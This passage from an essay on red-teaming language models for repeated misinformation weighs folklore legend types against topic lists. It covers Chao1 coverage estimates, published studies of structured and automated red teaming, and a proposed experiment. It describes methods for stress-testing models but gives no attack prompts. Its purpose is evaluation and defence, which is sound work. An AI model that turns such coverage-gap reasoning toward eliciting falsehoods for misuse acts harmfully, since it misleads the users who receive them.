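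The estimate also depends on how broad the headings are. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied Chao1 to items of text collected for several benchmarks, grouping them by how many words they shared. With a strict rule, nearly every item was its own kind and the total appeared to have no limit. With a looser rule, the same data gave estimates of about 191 kinds for one benchmark and 550 for another. An estimate of 35 legend types therefore can't be interpreted without the rules that define a type.

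Chao1 also assumes a random sample, which red teams don't collect. When a prompt exposes a failure, testers usually write more like it. Suppose the team follows up on five of the types it has seen only once and gets two more failures of each. Each of those types has now appeared three times, so f1 falls to 5 and the estimate falls to 27.5, although the team has learned nothing about the types it hasn't found.

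Working through a list can cause the opposite error. If a team tries each heading once and finds one failure under each of 25 headings, every type appears exactly once and f2 is zero. The usual substitute formula for that case is observed + (n − 1)/n × f1(f1 − 1)/2, where n is the number of failures. It gives an estimate of 313 types.

| Situation | Types found | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated total |
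| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original 60 failures | 25 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| Coders split two types by mistake | 27 | 14 | 3 | 60 |
| Testers follow up five rare types | 25 | 5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Testers find one failure under each of 25 headings | 25 | 25 | 0 | 313 |

An estimate of 313 is impossible if the list has only 40 headings and coders must use one of them. *Estimating the Richness of a Population* deals with such limits in archaeology, using an example with at most 108 artifact classes. A limit makes sense when the list is complete, but people keep inventing stories. A catalogue of falsehoods needs a heading for unclassified failures, and coders should group the failures under it by plot before anyone calculates an estimate.

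The bias from chosen tests may shrink with enough testing. Böhme applied the estimators to AFL, which generates test inputs automatically and uses earlier results to choose later ones. Over a total of 8.2 months of testing on six programs, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. A red team that writes a few hundred prompts can't rely on this improvement.

Another solution is to weight the results. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that ecologists already correct for searching more heavily in places where they have found a species, and suggests developing similar corrections for software. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides one for AI. If questions about immigrants make up 1% of what users ask but 10% of the tests, each new kind of failure on those questions counts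 as a tenth. This requires testers to know these proportions and include every kind of question that users ask. Red teams rarely meet either condition, so estimates from their results partly reflect how they searched.

A team could avoid the problem by grading a random sample of ordinary conversations, but the sample would have to be large. Li and colleagues tested their method on records of coding agents, with the failures sorted into 538 categories. On average, they had to examine 3,045 sessions before they could conclude, with 95% confidence, that the next session had less than a 10% chance of containing a new kind of failure. Legends are probably much rarer in ordinary chats than failures are in coding sessions, so most of a random sample would contain nothing to classify.

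### What lists of categories have achieved

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave human testers structured instructions instead of asking them to look for any kind of harm. Each instruction combined up to five elements, such as a rule for the model to break, a type of use and, for some rules, a demographic group. In January 2024, 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations with a Google model.

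Weidinger and colleagues compared samples of these conversations with two earlier collections from more open-ended red teaming, one by Anthropic and one from the DEF CON hacker conference. They mapped all the conversations by similarity of meaning and divided the map into 20 clusters. By eye, the structured conversations were spread about as widely as the others, so specific instructions did not seem to narrow the search. However, the collections came from different projects, and nobody randomly assigned testers to specific or open-ended instructions.

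The instructions did control what people tested. The two largest clusters, on gender and race bias and on racism, contained 42% of the structured conversations, and the instructions emphasized both subjects. The random combinations also showed that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender than its results for each alone would predict.

Weidinger and colleagues also mapped real conversations that users had flagged for bad model behavior. Two clusters, one on advice and recommendations and the other on software and image analysis, contained 44% of the flagged conversations but no more than about 1% of any red-teaming collection. Some of this difference is harmless, since users may flag code that doesn't work, which the red teams weren't looking for. But the difference still shows how a team can cover its list well while rarely testing the subjects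 on which users report problems.

A controlled experiment in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) gives better evidence that a list can help. The paper introduced CheckList, a method built around a list of language abilities, such as handling negation and the order of events. The researchers divided eighteen people into three equal groups and gave them two hours to test a model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. The table gives each group's average per person.

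| Help provided | Tests written | Abilities tested | Serious bugs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates for writing tests | 13.5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

People given only the list found two and a half times as many serious bugs as people with no help. The number of abilities tested measures only list coverage. The number of bugs is closer to a measure of failure coverage, although two bugs can be of the same kind. The groups were small. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but another person's ratings gave nearly identical totals. The list may have worked well partly because the model was bad at many of the abilities on it. A list of abilities the model already had would have wasted the testers' time.

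*Beyond Testers' Biases* (Yang, Rustogi and colleagues, 2023) found a more limited benefit. Twenty graduate students tested whether ChatGPT could judge a text's position on feminism or climate change. Each student tested one topic with Weaver, a tool that suggests related concepts, and the other without it. With Weaver, they identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and these covered 47.7% more clusters. Without it, they increasingly returned to clusters they had already covered.

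But the students found about 11 failing cases whether or not they had the suggestions. Yang and colleagues expect that people with suggestions would find more in a longer session because the others would run out of ideas, but they didn't test this. They also didn't report whether the failures were more varied with suggestions, which is needed to measure failure coverage. The tool also introduced blind spots. Students who used it rarely considered science and technology careers when testing feminism, although students without it often did.

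Automated testing can benefit from categories too. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports on a program that found 47 vulnerabilities in an open OpenAI model. It found them at 3.9 times the rate of human experts given the same number of queries, and it found problems in all six of its categories. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from the categories, because it also replaced people with a program. But when the researchers removed the requirement to cover every category, the program developed blind spots. Six broad categories are much easier to cover than several hundred legend types, though.

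More detailed headings don't necessarily lead to more failures. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports 22,500 tests that a program ran on five models under varying instructions. The success rate was 18.3% when the instructions named a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower one and 17.3% when they added a specific example. The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm, and the broadest worked best for harm to people's autonomy. These rates don't show how many kinds of failure the program found, and none of the harms was a legend. But they are a reason to try both broader and narrower headings before assuming that legend types are the right level of detail.

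Feffer and colleagues describe coverage as "a design decision rather than a discovery". The kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as the choice of model, which changed them by about 1.31. A report that a team found few failures of some kind is therefore hard to interpret unless the team also publishes what it asked its testers to look for.

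### The argument for folklore types

These studies used lists of abilities, harms or concepts. The argument that a list of legend types would improve failure coverage rests on four premises:

- Failures cluster by type, so a model that repeats one variant of a legend is more likely to repeat another.
- Types last longer than individual claims, so a list of them will remain useful.
- Testers overlook some types when they have no list.
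- Prompts based on a type expose variants that the testers had not seen.

There is little direct evidence that failures cluster by type, because existing audits rarely include several variants of one story. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that a few recurring patterns account for most failures and that each further pattern takes longer to find. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested this by counting the patterns found as the sample of failures grows. Its examples also include mistakes in arithmetic and dates, which have no plot.

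*ProbeLLM* (2026) found that models with higher error rates had more clusters of failures, with a correlation of 0.864. Even if failures were scattered at random over all possible kinds, a model that made more errors would make more kinds of error, so the correlation doesn't show that failures concentrate in particular clusters.

The bushfire experiment offers some support, since models that no longer produced the number 183 still repeated the accusation of arson with other numbers. But those models were all trained on one rumor, so their answers don't show that training on one legend makes a model more likely to repeat another version of it.

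There is also a small piece of evidence against clustering. The claims that vaccines contain microchips and that fluoridated water causes cancer both accuse health authorities of putting something harmful into people's bodies, so a folklorist could reasonably give them a common motif. Yet in the study by Jia and colleagues, models that denied the microchip claim did not deny the fluoride claim, so the shared motif did not produce the same answers. Two claims can't settle the question, and the fluoride claim is closer to a belief than a legend.

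The premise that types outlast claims has much better support. The rumors about stolen pets in Stockton and Springfield were more than 40 years apart, and the rumor about a suitcase full of ballots has returned in several elections. But folklore indexes exaggerate this persistence because their compilers favor stories that have lasted. To estimate how long types usually last, researchers would have to track every rumor from a particular month, including the ones people soon forgot.

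People can also keep repeating a type of falsehood after models stop. Developers may train a model to reject a famous legend, even in versions it hasn't seen. The type would then still be useful to folklorists, but testing for it would waste a red team's time.

Testers seem to overlook things when they have no list, as the studies of CheckList and Weaver found. Automated testers have a related problem. In the three runs described in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a program that learned from its successes produced prompts that were 37–39% less varied by the twelfth round, while its success rate stayed above the starting level. Part of the drop in variety came from changes in prompt length. The experiment had no comparison group that used a list of categories, so it doesn't show that a list would have kept the prompts varied.

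This evidence supports using a list, but not necessarily one from folklore. A list of topics such as vaccines, elections and food might remind testers of just as many stories. Another option, used in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), is to have a language model describe models' wrong answers and sort the descriptions into a hierarchy. These categories fit the failures already observed, but they can't include a heading for a failure that nobody has seen. A folklore index can include one because its entries come from people's stories, though *Finding Trolls Under Bridges* (2022) lists missing motifs among the criticisms of Thompson's index.

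The premise that prompts based on a type expose new variants has the least evidence and is easy to test badly. For example, a tester could take the Springfield rumor, change the town and the accused group, and ask a model why the event happened. If the model accepts the story, it may only be going along with the question's false presupposition, as models did with invented stories about German politicians. The new version is also not yet a recurring falsehood, because nobody has circulated it.

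A fair test would ask neutrally about variants that people have told but the testers have not seen. If it also included invented variants, it would need equally plausible invented stories that match no known legend. A model that accepted the variants more often than these stories would probably have learned something about the plot.

### Refutation as a rival explanation

A rival view is that a model's answer depends on how well people have refuted the particular claim, regardless of its motif. This would explain the different answers about microchips and fluoride, and why models more often rejected fabrications that fact-checkers had debunked. Neither result proves it, however.

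If the rival view is right, a red team should prioritize claims by how little reliable text exists about them. It would test a new rumor about a little-known town before a famous legend with thousands of debunkings, even if the rumor's plot matched no legend and the famous legend had many variants.

The two views lead to different predictions about a new variant that nobody has refuted. Suppose someone retells a much-debunked legend but sets it in a new town, and on the same day someone else starts an equally plausible rumor with an unfamiliar plot. If only refutation of the exact claim matters, a model should be about equally likely to repeat either. If models learn about plots, earlier debunkings of the legend may make the model less likely to accept the new variant, or earlier repetitions may make it more likely to.

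Both views could also be partly right. Fact-checkers know some types well and refute each new variant quickly, but they overlook other types. A model that fails on one variant of an overlooked type would then tend to fail on the others, even if the plot itself had no effect. Type would still help a red team predict failures, particularly when the team is testing a closed model and can't count refutations in its training data.

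### A proposed test

An experiment could separate these possibilities. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are only examples.

Researchers would choose 40 legend types and collect six documented variants of each, or 240 false claims in all. They would add some true stories with similar plots, such as the cat-eating case in Canton. Before the red teaming began, they would ask a model about each claim many times, in both neutral and leading wording. They would then know which of the 240 claims the model repeats, and could measure failure coverage within that set directly instead of estimating it with Chao1.

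The testers would see three variants of each of 30 types. The researchers would hold out the other three variants, along with all the variants of the remaining ten types, which would represent gaps in the catalogue. They would randomly assign the testers to three groups:

- One group would get the 90 visible claims sorted by folklore type.
- Another would get the same claims sorted under an equal number of topic labels.
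- A free-form group would get them in random order and test however it liked.

All three groups would see the same examples, so a difference in their results would come from how the researchers had organized the examples. They would also have the same budget for prompts and the same working time, including the time needed to sort the claims. Topic labels are probably quicker to assign, so the group using them might have more time left for testing.

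The main result would be the number of held-out claims that each group got the model to repeat in answer to neutral questions. Graders who didn't know which group had written a prompt would match the answers to the claims. They would count claims rather than folklore types, because counting types would unfairly favor a group that had used them. They would record any falsehoods outside the 240 separately.

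If the folklore group found more held-out claims than the other two groups, the taxonomy would have improved failure coverage. If the folklore and topic groups did equally well and both beat the free-form group, any sensible list would do, and the one that takes less work to make would be the better choice.

A separate analysis of the researchers' own questions would measure how much of the variation between claims the type explains. The statistical model that Feffer and colleagues used is a good template. It estimates the effects of specific features of the instructions and, separately, how much results vary between kinds of harm, sets of instructions and target models. For legends, the corresponding calculation would be

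share explained by type = Vtype / (Vtype + Vtopic + Vclaim)

Vtype is the variance in failure between types, Vtopic is the variance between topics, and Vclaim is the remaining variance between individual claims. The researchers would calculate the share twice, first controlling only for question wording, then also for each claim's support ratio and whether a fact-checker had covered it.

Suppose the three variances are 0.6, 0.2 and 1.2 before the additional controls, so type explains 30% of the variation. If they fall to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 afterward, type explains 10%, and most of its apparent effect was due to differences in refutation. Red teams could still use type as a rough guide when they can't measure refutation. If the share stayed near 30%, the plot itself would probably matter, though the researchers would also have to rule out differences in plausibility. If the share was close to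 zero even before the additional controls, knowing that a model had repeated one variant would not help predict its answer to another.

The number of types limits how precise these figures are. Feffer and colleagues estimated the variation between kinds of harm from only three kinds, so their result is rough. Forty types would give a better estimate, but researchers should repeat the analysis with a second coder's groupings, in case the result depends on who sorted the legends. They would also need to include models with open training corpora, because calculating a support ratio requires searching the corpus.

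The ten types missing from the catalogue would test whether using a catalogue leads testers to overlook what it omits. Compared with the free-form group, the folklore group might find more variants of the listed types but fewer legends of the missing types, much as Weaver's suggestions drew students away from science and technology. If so, a red team could reserve part of its budget for testing without the list.
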